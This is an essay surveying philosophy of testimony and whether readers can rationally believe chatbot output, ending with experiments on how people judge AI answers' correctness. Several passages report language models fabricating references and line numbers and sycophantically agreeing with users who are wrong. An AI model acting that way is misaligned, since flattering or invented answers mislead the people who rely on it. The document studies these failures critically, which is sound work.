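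Michaelian accepts a version of Fricker's argument that hearers need evidence, but denies that monitoring provides it. He concludes that people know less from testimony than they suppose, not that gullibility is fine, as his title might suggest. Research on how people discover lies in everyday life persuades him that only moderate pessimism is warranted. Shieber (2012), in *Against Credibility*, instead rejects the requirement to monitor, arguing that it is untenable given the evidence of how speakers and hearers behave. A reader who is sure that ordinary people learn a great deal from each other will probably side with Shieber. Graham, in *Deception detection research*, adds that several prominent philosophers had relied on the popular belief that liars give themselves away, which the research has refuted.

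The objection is strong, but it covers only half of Fricker's requirement. Michaelian grants, for the sake of argument, that people judge competence well, and Fricker never thought that people judge competence from a speaker's manner. A hearer who knows that her neighbour is a plumber has good reason to believe him about the boiler, even if she reads faces badly. Fricker could also drop the appeal to demeanour and keep the rest of her view, telling hearers to consider what a speaker would gain by lying.

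Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson offered another defence of monitoring in 2006, which Michaelian discusses. They compare it to memory. People accept a memory if it passes an unconscious check of how vivid it is and whether it fits with their other beliefs, and hearers may check testimony in the same way. On this view, anti-reductionists can require monitoring too, since a person can believe by default while staying alert to reasons for doubt.

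This answers the complaint that monitoring would be exhausting, but not Michaelian's objection, because an inaccurate check does not become more accurate by being unconscious. He agrees that the process works for memory, where research supports it, but finds no such support for detecting lies. One exception is a study by Anderson and colleagues, in which people detected lies no better than chance but reported noticing different cues in true and false statements. They may have picked up some information that did not affect their verdicts.

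Herbert (2025) goes further in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, arguing that monitoring is redundant if all that matters is that hearers end up with mostly true beliefs. Its defenders therefore need to say what else it is good for. They might say that an attentive hearer deserves more credit for a true belief than a lucky hearer does, which may well be true but would not show that monitoring helps hearers avoid error.

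### Vigilance and reputation

Dan Sperber and colleagues coined the term "epistemic vigilance" in a 2010 paper. According to Michaelian's *the evolution of testimony*, they argue that humans evolved mechanisms for evaluating what others tell them, and that communication could not have remained reliable without these mechanisms. If listeners believed everything, speakers would gain by misleading them, and listeners would eventually do better to ignore speech.

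Mercier (2017), a co-author of the 2010 paper, describes three of the checks. People compare a message with what they already believe, adjust their trust to the source's competence and goodwill, and evaluate any arguments the source gives. None of these depends on reading a face. Sperber and colleagues also stress reputation. People remember who misled them and warn others, so speakers who want to be believed in the future have a reason to be honest. Laboratory studies of lying mostly leave this out because volunteers judge strangers they will never meet again.

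Reputation is a better guide than demeanour for hearers deciding whom to trust. They can favour people with good records and people who would lose something by lying. But a bad record forms only when someone discovers an error and connects it with a name.

Michaelian replies that this overstates how much vigilance contributes to reliable communication. He defends what he calls a quasi-Reidian view, which is more optimistic about communication and puts more weight on speakers' honesty than on hearers' ability to detect lies. Big Think reports a similar doubt from Shieber, who accepts that people are vigilant but denies that their vigilance reliably separates truth from falsehood. The disagreement is hard to settle by observation, because speakers who rarely lie may be honest or may be deterred by vigilant hearers, and in the second case hearers will seldom have a lie to catch.

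In *In Trust We Trust*, Levy (2022) moves much of the responsibility for judging what to believe from individual hearers to the networks they belong to. One of his examples is a Twitter account that claimed to belong to an anonymous anthropology professor at Arizona State University. In July 2020 a neuroscientist announced that the professor had died of COVID-19, but she later admitted that she had invented the professor. Some of the people taken in blamed themselves because there had been warning signs, such as stock photographs and requests for donations that gave the neuroscientist's payment details.

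Levy thinks that the people who believed the anonymous professor behaved responsibly, because a professor who feared for her job might well have used stock photographs and let a friend collect the money. He distinguishes implicit vigilance, which runs in the background and leaves trust intact, from explicit vigilance, which tends to destroy it. The evidence about most people is ambiguous, so once a person starts looking for signs of deceit, a friendly colleague seems manipulative and a nervous one seems to be hiding something. An attempt to trust slightly less can therefore end in distrusting nearly everyone. Levy adds that the suspicion would fall hardest on people whom others already believe too little because of prejudice.

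Nobody can check everything. A 2015 paper on the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, had more than 5,000 authors, and none of them could have verified all the others' work. Levy concludes that members of a well-functioning network should trust by default and rely on the network to catch frauds. In 2018, for example, a journal and several reporters exposed a series of hoax papers when they tried to confirm the identity of one supposed author. By then, journals had accepted seven of the 20 papers.

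Levy takes the survival of trust as good evidence that people are discriminating enough, but it is weaker evidence than he suggests because a network can survive many errors that nobody finds. His advice also depends on belonging to a network that works, and a newcomer may not be able to tell whether theirs does. But he makes a serious case against asking everyone for reflective trust. If examining a relationship can ruin it, a person might have more knowledge and better friends by not examining it.

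### The assurance view

Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman think that when a speaker tells someone something, the speaker offers an assurance and takes responsibility for the truth of what they say. The hearer has a reason to believe it because the speaker has offered that assurance. This differs from the view discussed so far, in which a speaker's word is evidence, something like a thermometer reading. On Hinchman's account, the speaker intends the hearer to gain a reason to believe what is said, to recognize that intention, and to gain the reason by recognizing it.

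The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a fingerprint to explain how evidence differs from an assurance. A fingerprint you leave in an ice cream shop is evidence that you were there whether or not you meant to leave it, but you cannot give someone an assurance by accident. Defenders of the assurance view conclude that an assurance is a different kind of reason for belief from evidence.

In Lackey's objection, your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open while Evelyn eavesdrops. Evelyn knows your friend as well as you do and is equally good at judging testimony. Your friend assured only you, but Evelyn seems to have just as much reason to believe that the shop is open. If so, the assurance adds nothing to your reasons for believing it.

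A defender could reply that you may complain to your friend if the shop turns out to be closed, and Evelyn may not. But this difference concerns what your friend owes you, and doesn't make the shop any more likely to be open. The view seems better as an account of what people owe each other when they speak than of when to believe them. Young children are also a problem for the view, because Hinchman's conditions involve intentions about other people's recognition of intentions. Children typically can't follow such thoughts until they are five or six, long after they start learning from their parents.

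On the assurance view, selective trust means accepting assurances from some people and declining them from others. The listener still cannot decide whose to accept from the assurance alone, since a confident fraud offers one too. The view does explain why disbelief can offend. A person who replies "I'll look that up" to a friend is treating the friend's assurance as just another piece of evidence.

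### Trust as not asking

C. Thi Nguyen describes trust as an unquestioning attitude that people can take toward objects as well as other people. A person who trusts her calendar does not wonder each morning whether an appointment is missing from it. Nguyen thinks people need this attitude because their minds are limited and they could hardly act if they kept every question open. It lets them use things outside themselves almost as they use their own memories.

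Levy's view of trust is narrower than Nguyen's. He treats the feeling of betrayal as the test, and thinks that a driver whose reliable car won't start will normally feel only disappointment. Levy and Nguyen both separate trust from reliance. In Levy's paper, a climber with nothing better than a frayed rope relies on it but doubts it the whole way across. With a sound rope, she might not think about it at all, which Nguyen would count as trust.

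Someone who trusts reflectively has asked questions about a source and can give the answers, but she can later slip into this unquestioning attitude. A translator might test a dictionary against words she knows well, find it reliable, and then use it for years without another thought. She can still defend her trust, but it may outlast the reasons for it. If a new edition is carelessly edited, she is unlikely to notice because she has stopped checking, and she will behave just like someone who never tested the dictionary at all.

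A person can also be selective about which sources to trust and then believe everything in them without question. The translator rejected two worse dictionaries, but she now accepts every entry in the one she kept, including the misprints.

### Writing whose author is absent

Philosophers have worried about written testimony for much longer than they have argued about reductionism. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates compares writing to painting. Painted figures look alive but cannot answer questions. Written words likewise seem to show understanding, but a reader who asks what they mean gets only the same words again. Socrates adds that a text reaches people it was never meant for and needs its author to defend it against unfair attacks. Plato presumably did not think these objections decisive, since he made them in writing.

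Fricker's hearer can observe a speaker's manner, but a reader cannot. If Michaelian is right, the reader does not lose much protection against lies. Judging competence is the larger problem. Fricker lets a hearer assume competence on everyday subjects, but these make up little of most books, so the reader needs to know who wrote the book and how the author came to know about its subject. Without the author's name, or at least a publisher she has reason to trust, she has very little basis for judging competence. An anti-reductionist such as Burge would let her believe an anonymous pamphlet that makes sense and gives no cause for doubt, and this is the case in which his view is hardest to accept.

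Unlike the other views, the assurance view distinguishes between readers whom the author addresses and readers whom the author doesn't. A textbook author addresses whoever opens the book and takes responsibility for its contents. Someone who writes a private letter assures only the recipient, so a historian who reads it a century later is in Evelyn's position. Historians still learn a great deal from such letters, which again suggests that an assurance isn't necessary. An anonymous author may sincerely accept responsibility for a claim, but readers can't hold him to it.

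Reputation can be a better safeguard for writing than for speech because a text repeats the same words to everyone, which is what Socrates disliked about writing. Critics can check those words and quote them back at the author years later, while a speaker can deny what he said. But this requires an author who wants to protect his name and readers who do the checking.

Socrates was surely right that questions help. A reader who can ask what a sentence means, or how its author knows it, may find a gap they would miss by reading alone. It is less clear whether questions would expose an insincere author. The invented professor on Twitter could answer questions, and sometimes answered ones that people had asked the neuroscientist who made her up. Some followers later saw this as one of the warning signs, but at the time it had seemed like two friends helping each other.

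## Philosophical arguments about believing AI text

Once the followers of the neuroscientist who invented the anonymous professor found out, they could say who had knowingly deceived them and how, but a reader who discovers that a chatbot has made up a dissertation title has nobody to accuse. Philosophers disagree about whether such a reader has believed someone's testimony, misread an instrument or played along with a fiction. They also disagree about which ordinary ways of checking a source still work when the text has no author.

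### Testimony without a testifier

Most accounts of testimony exclude machines. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds three assumptions behind this. A testifier must intend to tell the hearer something, be open to criticism as a rational and responsible agent, and be something people can trust and not merely rely on. He accepts that chatbots meet none of these conditions, but he thinks philosophers still need a name for what happens when someone learns from one. Fricker calls automated station announcements "fake testimony", but she grants that a passenger who finds out nobody is speaking still has good reason to believe them.

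Freiman calls it "AI-testimony" and sets three conditions:

1. The output states a proposition, or lets the reader infer one.
2. An AI generated the content and an algorithm delivered it, with no other person directly involved.
3. The reader experiences the output much as they would experience the same message from a human, which is a matter of degree.

The second condition excludes a defibrillator's recorded instruction to attach the pads and a phone reading out a text message from your brother, because a person composed the words in both cases. It allows a virtual assistant's sentence reporting how many COVID-19 vaccine doses people have received, a number the assistant looked up, and a language model's answer about almost anything.

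Freiman's formal definition of gaining knowledge by AI-testimony also requires the proposition to be true, but the definition is still too generous. Suppose a model guesses an obscure person's birthday and happens to be right. The output meets every condition, so the reader would count as knowing the birthday, even though she was only lucky. The definition needs a further condition about reliability, which is what a reader most needs help with. A more humanlike voice makes the output a clearer case of AI-testimony without making it more likely to be correct.

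Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*, reject even the weaker term "quasi-testimony", which some philosophers use for machine output that resembles testimony. They argue that human testimony is valuable because social norms govern it and people who break them lose their reputation. They draw on Paul Faulkner, who holds that a hearer who trusts a speaker expects the hearer's dependence to be part of her reason for being honest. A patient's dependence can motivate a dermatologist to be honest, but not a program, so on this view people can rely on a chatbot but not trust it.

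Álvarez and Espinosa open their paper with a boy in chronic pain who saw 17 doctors before his mother entered his medical records into ChatGPT and got an accurate diagnosis. One success is little evidence of how often ChatGPT would be right, but it does show that a chatbot with no reputation to lose can succeed where doctors, who do have reputations to lose, failed. Accountability gives speakers a reason to be careful, but it doesn't prevent all mistakes.

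### Instruments and make-believe

Readers can instead treat the output as an instrument reading. *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, by Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, uses the term "computational beliefs" for beliefs that people form from it. These are a type of instrument-based belief, like a belief about the temperature formed by reading a thermometer. Because instruments can't be sincere or insincere, this view leaves only the question of competence.

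A chatbot's reliability is harder to state than that of a thermometer, which measures one thing and has a likely error its maker can specify. A chatbot takes questions on almost any subject, accepts follow-up questions and may change its answer when a user objects. In March 2023 one of the researchers asked ChatGPT when the Mona Lisa was painted and got the year 1802, while Google's search page gave 1503. An error that large would be reason to discard a thermometer, but it is very weak evidence of how well the same chatbot translates French. For similar reasons, Magnus doubts that an overall rate of true output means much, since it would vary with the model, the topic and the wording of the prompt. Benchmarks now publish such rates for individual models, but a reader still can't infer from an average over 6,000 questions whether the answer to her own question is true.

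*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) starts from the problem that, according to most philosophical theories of language, chatbot output has no meaning. One argument is that words refer to things through causal or social links to earlier uses, and machines lack the right links. Another is that speakers mean something by intending to communicate it, and chatbots have no intentions. A third is that someone follows a convention only if they could have done otherwise, and a program does what it is programmed to do. Yet a person who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso learns from the answer that it is Ouagadougou.

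Mallory's solution is that users play a game of make-believe in which a character is speaking to them. People often learn real facts through make-believe. If someone says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, the listener imagines Italy as a boot and finds out where Crotone is. Similarly, a pocket calculator doesn't know what numerals mean, but people still treat the marks on its screen as answers.

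Mallory uses this account to defend the secretary of Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist. She had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum considered this delusional. Mallory thinks she was no more deluded than a theatregoer who cries when a character dies, and that she may simply have wanted privacy while typing about her personal life.

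That describes users more kindly and, for most of them, probably more accurately. It explains how people can learn from a chatbot, but not when they do. Mallory separates these questions deliberately because he thinks reliability depends on how each system works. A made-up dissertation title fits the game as well as the real one, and a player who doesn't check it will still believe it afterward.

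### The charge of bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced without concern for whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth to avoid it. Hicks and colleagues applied the term to ChatGPT's output in 2024, as several writers had before them. Magnus agrees that chatbot output can only be bullshit. Telling the program to answer truthfully gives it more words to process and changes the probabilities of its next words, but it still has no concern for the truth.

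Even if chatbots produce what Frankfurt called bullshit, text written without concern for the truth, readers can have good reason to believe some of it. A thermometer has no concern for the truth either, but people have good reason to believe it because its reading depends on the temperature. Chatbot output can depend on the facts in a similar way. Models get Einstein's birthday right because many people who cared about the truth wrote it down. With obscure birthdays, the output no longer depends on the facts in this way and is much closer to what Frankfurt had in mind. The charge of bullshit applies equally to both answers, so it cannot help a reader decide which one to doubt.

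### The case for machine assertion

Some philosophers are more willing to apply theories of language to machines. Mallory mentions Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who extended theories of meaning to cover machines in 2021, and Freiman and Boaz Miller, who proposed in a 2020 paper to revise speech act theory to describe what bots do. Philosophers who take this view have good replies to several of the arguments against it.

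Mallory himself remarks that philosophers seldom explain why a program trained on a huge amount of human writing would lack the causal links between words and what they refer to. A child who has never been to Baghdad can refer to the city using a name learned from other people. One possible reply is that the child, unlike the program, intends to use the name as others do, but then the argument that programs can't refer depends on the argument that they have no intentions.

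Intention may not be necessary either. Readers learn from Sylvia Plath's diaries, which were published after her death, although diarists usually don't write to inform anyone. Jennifer Lackey's definition of testimony allows for such cases, because it counts a speaker as testifying if she reasonably intends to convey some information or if others reasonably take her words to convey it. Chatbot output seems to meet the second condition, but Lackey also requires that testimony come from a person, with desires and motives. A defender of machine assertion can fairly ask what this requirement adds if readers already reasonably take the words as information. An opponent can reply that Plath at least meant what she wrote.

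Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that a machine cannot be insincere. If its output doesn't match its internal state, it has broken down, whereas a person in the same position may be lying. He thought that real assertion requires being able to choose whether to say what one believes, so machines cannot assert. Álvarez and Espinosa rely on this argument, but it applies better to the machines of 1973 than to chatbots.

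Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, cites research by Sharma and colleagues (2024) on sycophancy, the tendency of models trained on human ratings to agree with users even when the users are wrong. Such a model might give the correct date in answer to a neutral question, but a wrong date if the user has already suggested it. This behaviour comes from training that rewarded agreement, not from a malfunction. The model does not intend to mislead, so calling it insincere would go too far, but Williams's account does not describe this behaviour well.

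Magnus gives a different reason for doubt, arguing that a chatbot has a model of discourse but no model of the world. A critic might point to Othello-GPT, a language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on records of the board game Othello. They found good evidence that it represented the state of the board internally. Magnus replies that Othello-GPT saw only game records, while a chatbot's training also includes discussions of the game's history and of Shakespeare's play. Any representation of the board would be part of a much larger model of discourse, and other text could overwhelm it. This may be true, but it shows only that a chatbot's grasp of the game is fragile.

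Even if machines can assert things, they face no consequences for being wrong. Freiman would assign responsibility to the people and companies behind them, though he leaves open how they should divide it. A reader could accept this with or without calling the output assertion, and would still not know whether to believe the next answer.

### When a person passes the text on

People often read AI text that someone has shared under their own name. TsviBT argues in *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, that readers care mainly about the thinking behind the words. Someone who asserts something stakes some reputation on it, can answer questions about it and may later correct it. TsviBT claims that AI text offers none of this. Even if language models turn out to have minds, the text would still not be the testimony of the person who pasted it.

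Commenters objected that current models do investigate, since they look things up, run code and correct their own mistakes. TsviBT answered that the post referred to investigation that leads to new concepts, which is a narrower claim than the post makes. Another commenter imagined two posts. One contains a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, a famous unproven claim about whole numbers. The other contains interviews with Vietnam veterans about human rights abuses. If both turned out to be AI output, the number would keep its value because anyone could check it, but the interviews would be worthless.

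Most questions that people ask chatbots fall between these cases. A reader could check a drug's side effects herself, but she asked the chatbot to avoid doing that. Knowing who wrote the answer would help her even if the wording stayed the same. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who argued in July 2026 that expert authorship is evidence about the quality of evidence. Knowing that an expert wrote a text helps readers with limited time decide how closely to check the details.

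One commenter on Daily Nous had always assumed that a difficult passage by a human author made sense and would be worth the effort, but saw no reason to assume this when reading philosophy that Claude had generated. Others pointed out that publication in a leading journal is such strong evidence of quality that it hardly matters who wrote the article. Expert review can evidently replace some of an author's authority, but nobody reviews a chatbot's answer to a private question before the reader sees it.

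### Five tests for an unfamiliar source

Magnus considers five ways people commonly judge claims they find online and argues that chatbots frustrate all of them to some degree. His main example comes from the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, which he used in 2023. Many chatbots can now search the web and cite what they find, so his conclusions need rechecking.

People often believe a claim because it comes from an established authority. Magnus denies that a chatbot could be such an authority. He points out that proper citation means consulting sources and querying library records, whereas a language model produces text that resembles a citation. A chatbot with search does query records, which answers part of this objection. But the authority then belongs to the page the chatbot cites, and readers have to open that page to benefit from its authority.

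Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, warns that a fabricated reference looks the same as a real one. He cites a 2026 check of research proposals written by a leading model, which found that 44.5% of the references were fabricated. The model had no access to the literature, so the figure doesn't apply to systems with search. A commenter on Daily Nous asked Claude for the source of a couplet from an epic poem, and it named several wrong works. When the commenter supplied the right one, Claude invented book and line numbers. The commenter doesn't say whether search was on, and one anecdote can't establish an error rate. Even so, readers can't treat a citation as support for a claim until they have checked it.

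Plausible style is a worse test, and search does not improve it. Magnus borrows a distinction from the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans between being able to talk like a specialist and being able to contribute to the subject. The two abilities usually go together in people but not in language models. Kubsch adds that readers who think of science as a matter of technical vocabulary are especially likely to be misled, because they take jargon as a sign of quality.

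Readers can recognize some unreliable answers by their implausible content. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a little-known idea in the philosophy of science. ChatGPT answered that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader who knows only the name of the thesis can see that two of these names are wrong and will distrust the rest of the answer. But Magnus thinks readers should not accept an answer just because it sounds plausible. Unlike a person who sincerely asserts something, a chatbot has not distinguished its claim from a guess.

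That seems too strict. If a reader knows that a chatbot is nearly always right about a certain kind of question, she has a reason to believe a plausible answer of that kind, whether or not the chatbot can tell assertions from guesses. It is difficult, though, to know how often the chatbot is right and to decide whether that is often enough. Kubsch cites a 2026 audit in which physicians judged 5–13% of public chatbots' answers to patients' questions unsafe. A similar error rate might be tolerable for film trivia, but not for medicine.

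Readers can also check a source on topics they already know and, if it does well, believe it on others. Magnus calls this calibration, but "spot-checking" is a better name, since calibration already means the match between confidence and accuracy. When he asked ChatGPT directly about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, the reply was that it had no information. He also tried starting with the related argument from inductive risk, according to which scientists must consider the consequences of being wrong when deciding whether they have enough evidence. The answer could be quite good. But when he then asked how inductive risk related to the thesis, he got several paragraphs that were often terrible. A reader who knew about inductive risk would have checked the first answer, found it accurate and believed the second.

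Magnus says it would be a coincidence if an ordinary source stopped being reliable exactly where the reader's knowledge ended. This is less of a coincidence for a language model than he suggests, because models do best on facts that appear often in their training text, and readers are also most likely to know these facts. Someone who checks a chatbot on Einstein's birthday and then asks for an obscure physicist's has tested it where it is most reliable. Kalai's question about his own dissertation was a much better spot-check, because he knew the answer and few other people had written about it.

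Search should help a chatbot with an obscure topic if a good page about it exists. A chatbot with search would probably no longer make the mistake Magnus describes, because Magnus's article about it is now online. But search doesn't remove the general problem, because obscure topics have fewer pages, and readers will find it harder to tell whether the chatbot has found a good one.

His last test is to compare several sources and believe what they agree on. He thinks asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than asking once. How much the extra answers help depends on whether they contain the same mistakes. Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and when both are wrong they give the same wrong answer one time in ten. They will agree on the right answer for 64% of questions and on a wrong one for 0.4%, so an answer they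 agree on is right more than 99% of the time. If the second source simply copies the first, an answer they agree on is right only 80% of the time. Chatbots trained on similar text presumably fall in between. Letting them search the web can make matters worse if they all find the same mistaken page.

Disagreement is more useful, as the three different titles for Kalai's dissertation showed, and Magnus is too pessimistic about it. He is more convincing when he says that comparing sources takes time, and that a reader who is going to consult an encyclopedia anyway may not need the chatbot. Asking a second model to check the first doesn't avoid the work either. Kubsch points out that the reader then has to decide whether to accept the second model's assessment, and a third model would only postpone the decision.

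Magnus admits that his survey doesn't prove that chatbots can never deserve trust, since readers can combine these tests and may find others. He advises readers not to trust a chatbot without a reason they can explain clearly, so he is asking for reflective trust. The tests that could provide a reason, such as opening a citation or asking about something obscure that the reader already knows, all take some effort, and people may judge by style because it takes none.

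### Whether confident wording depends on the content

In his argument about plausible content, Magnus claims that how confident or timid a chatbot sounds is set independently of what it claims. Steyvers and colleagues found that model confidence tracks accuracy to some extent, but this does not refute him, because a model's internal probabilities could carry information that never reaches its wording.

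OpenAI's comparison of two models on short factual questions is better evidence against him. The newer model declined about half of the questions and answered 46% of the rest correctly, nearly double the older model's rate. If it had declined at random, it would have needed to be able to answer almost twice as many questions correctly as the older model. More likely, it tended to decline questions it would have got wrong. If so, its wording depended on the content, at least in whether it gave an answer.

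He is closer to the truth about the answers that models do give. In the tests with impossible programming requests, most hallucinated responses contained no hedge, even those from the best models. A refusal or a hedge is therefore some evidence of doubt, but a confident tone deserves little weight.

### Fluency and helpfulness without the usual cost

*Caveat Usor* ("let the user beware"), a short abstract about trust and vigilance towards AI, takes a position between "trust enthusiasts", who want people to trust well-designed AI, and "trust sceptics", who think that only people can be trusted. On this view, users may stop questioning a system as long as they would start again if they saw signs that it was unreliable. The advice is sensible, but it assumes that there will be signs. Maynard proposes that chatbots may instead show the features that people take as signs of a good source.

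He calls these features "honest non-signals". They are honest because the chatbot really is fluent and helpful, and really has no personal stake in whether the reader believes it. They are non-signals because they don't carry the information they would carry in a person. A person who explains a difficult subject fluently has usually studied it, and one who patiently answers a stranger's questions is giving up time to do so. A language model produces fluent, helpful text with almost no effort, whether its training covered the subject well or poorly.

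People already discount some signals that take little effort to produce. Few are impressed when an advertiser calls a product the best, because any advertiser could say so and has a financial motive to. Maynard argues that readers don't discount chatbot output in the same way because it looks as though it took effort, responds to their own question and comes with no visible motive. Vigilant readers look for reasons to doubt a claim, and may accept it when they find none.

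He suggests four ways this could happen. Fluent statements feel truer. A warm and competent manner encourages people to trust a chatbot as they would a helpful expert. Users may also leave the evaluation to a chatbot, for example by asking it whether an argument is any good. Finally, models trained on people's ratings tend to agree with users, but without the signs of calculation that might give away a human flatterer.

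Some parts of this account have more support than others. Psychologists have found that fluency makes people more inclined to believe a statement, even when they know something that contradicts it, and that warnings do not remove the effect. The evidence for sycophancy in models is also good. But Maynard acknowledges that nobody has directly tested whether these effects together result in a failure of vigilance.

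He reports that in a 2025 experiment with nearly 77,000 participants and 19 language models, AI messages changed attitudes more than human ones did. The experiment measured short-term changes in attitude on particular topics. Such changes don't show that vigilance failed, because a good argument ought to change a reader's attitude. He also cites a survey of 666 people in which those who used AI more scored lower on critical thinking, but this may be because less critical people use AI more.

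A sharper test would compare AI text with equally fluent human writing. If readers give both the same extra credibility, the familiar effect of fluency is enough to explain it, but if they give the AI text more, that would support Maynard's hypothesis. He also suggests testing whether readers believe AI answers less readily when hedges are added.

Maynard speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable than others because they use AI more, may be too confident of spotting its mistakes, and are better at justifying what they have come to believe. This is somewhat at odds with his own list of conditions that should protect people. The list includes expertise, clear feedback about errors and comparison with other sources, and sophisticated users probably have more of all three. He might reply that a programmer who catches every invented function name can still be careless when asking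 about history, which is plausible but equally untested.

### Whether vigilance still protects readers

Mercier argued in a 2020 book that people are hard to deceive, and that most propaganda and advertising persuades far fewer of them than we tend to think. If he is right, chatbots might not be especially dangerous. Kubsch accepts his conclusion for human communication but denies that it extends to AI. Human speakers have reputations to protect and interests that others can weigh, and they eventually suffer consequences if their confidence turns out to be misplaced. Their confidence and fluency are therefore informative. Developers train models to produce what readers prefer, which includes sounding confident and fluent, but models don't face the same consequences. Readers may be as vigilant as ever but relying on cues that no longer indicate reliability.

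Kubsch thinks readers then fill the gap by imagining a speaker. Someone who thinks of science as certain and technical will picture an expert they have no standing to question. Someone whose community has been harmed by scientists may picture a speaker who deserves suspicion. Both would be judging an imagined character instead of the claim. He predicts that when readers lack the knowledge to assess a doubtful claim, well-calibrated ones will look elsewhere or suspend judgement, while others will rely on the imagined speaker. This hypothesis also still needs testing.

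The argument identifies a real difference between people and chatbots, but it covers only part of Mercier's case. Readers can still compare AI text with what they already believe and weigh the reasons it gives, and Kubsch agrees that they now have to depend on the content. He illustrates this with a student who asks why a ball bounces a little lower each time, and imagines three answers:

- Some of the ball's energy turns into heat and sound as it deforms against the floor. This is correct.
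- Each bounce simply uses up some of the energy. A student who knows that energy is conserved will notice the mistake.
- Gravity does negative work on the ball as it rises, and this dissipates some of its kinetic energy. This is wrong, because the ball gets that energy back on the way down, but it sounds like physics.

The last answer is the dangerous one because a student who can't quite connect it with what she knows may accept it because of its terminology. Checking the content protects readers on subjects they understand. They depend most on cues about the source when they don't understand the subject, and training has made those cues less informative.

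Mercier's defenders could add that accountability is weaker for AI text but still exists, because the companies behind chatbots have reputations and users who catch one making mistakes can switch to another. Maynard notes that people learned to be sceptical of advertising during the twentieth century and may learn to discount AI fluency too. But this learning depends on discovering errors, and many errors in AI answers go unnoticed.

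Kubsch also cites research from 2025 in which people preferred agreeable models and trusted them more. This supports his claim that training can produce what readers like, but it doesn't show that readers accept more falsehoods from a chatbot than from an equally confident person whose reputation is at stake. His disagreement with Mercier depends largely on that comparison. Kubsch acknowledges that researchers have yet to test vigilance as a measured disposition, especially when the AI is confidently wrong.

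## Experiments on readers given ordinary AI answers

Kubsch and Maynard both suspect that readers accept confident AI errors too easily. Whether they are right depends partly on how well people can tell wrong answers from right ones just by reading them, which Steyvers and colleagues measured. They asked 301 Americans to judge 40 AI answers each, and changed the length and wording of the answers for some participants to see what made people more confident. Other researchers have kept the words the same and changed the voice, the page layout or what readers knew about the author.

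### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, from high-school to professional level, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Participants saw the question, the model's answer and the model's explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. Each participant judged only one model and never saw its internal probabilities.

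In one question, a moving cart hits a stationary cart and sticks to it, and the model has to identify what the two carts then have in common. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity and gave a paragraph about inelastic collisions and the conservation of momentum. Readers who remember school physics can check that reasoning, but others might find a paragraph in favour of "linear momentum", one of the wrong options, just as convincing.

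Most participants evidently could not check the reasoning. The 122 people who read ordinary explanations had an AUC of 0.59 or 0.60, depending on the model, where 0.5 is chance. The models' probabilities had an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78, so they contained information about which answers were doubtful that was missing from the explanations.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that a model's explanation may sound assured even when the answer was a close call because, once the model has produced an answer, the most likely next words are ones that support it. They compare this to people liking an option more after choosing it. The idea is plausible, but their experiments did not test it.

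Participants were also overconfident about the exam answers. Their calibration errors were 0.26 for GPT-3.5 and 0.29 for PaLM 2, compared with 0.10 and 0.15 for the models' own probabilities. Some of this overconfidence could come from the large share of questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a large sample of trivia questions right, but only 63% of those in the experiment. However, the selection barely lowered PaLM 2's accuracy, from 51% on the full set to 50% on the selected questions, and its readers still had the largest calibration error.

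People who thought they knew a subject did about as well as the rest. On GPT-3.5's answers, participants who expected to get more than half of the questions on a topic right had an AUC of 0.60, against 0.58 for the others, and the calibration errors were almost identical. This is weak evidence about real experts, since nobody tested what participants knew.

### Longer explanations

Another 179 people read answers that the researchers had varied in two ways. The model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer, and it gave a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a typical short one had 34. With no explanation, participants saw only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

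Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and more confident still when the explanations were long. But the longer explanations did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their AUC, which measures this ability, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Length is a reasonable cue to reliability when the writer is a person, because someone who knows little about a subject usually runs out of things to say. But a language model can write 115 words in support of any of the four options.

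Both AUCs are below the 0.59 that people achieved with ordinary explanations, probably because the researchers assigned the hedges regardless of whether the model was unsure. Participants still lowered their confidence when they read "I am not sure", as they would with a person.

### Wording matched to the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the hedges carried information. They reused the ratings they had already collected, keeping only those where the wording matched the model's internal probability. For GPT-3.5, they kept ratings of the "not sure" version if the probability was 0.65 or lower, the "somewhat sure" version if it was between 0.65 and 0.75, and the "sure" version if it was higher.

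| Measure | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, model's own probabilities | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUC, readers of ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUC, readers of matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Calibration error, model's own probabilities | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Calibration error, readers of ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Calibration error, readers of matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

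Matched wording closed more than half of the AUC gap for GPT-3.5 and about half for GPT-4o mini. For GPT-4o mini, readers ended up better calibrated than the model.

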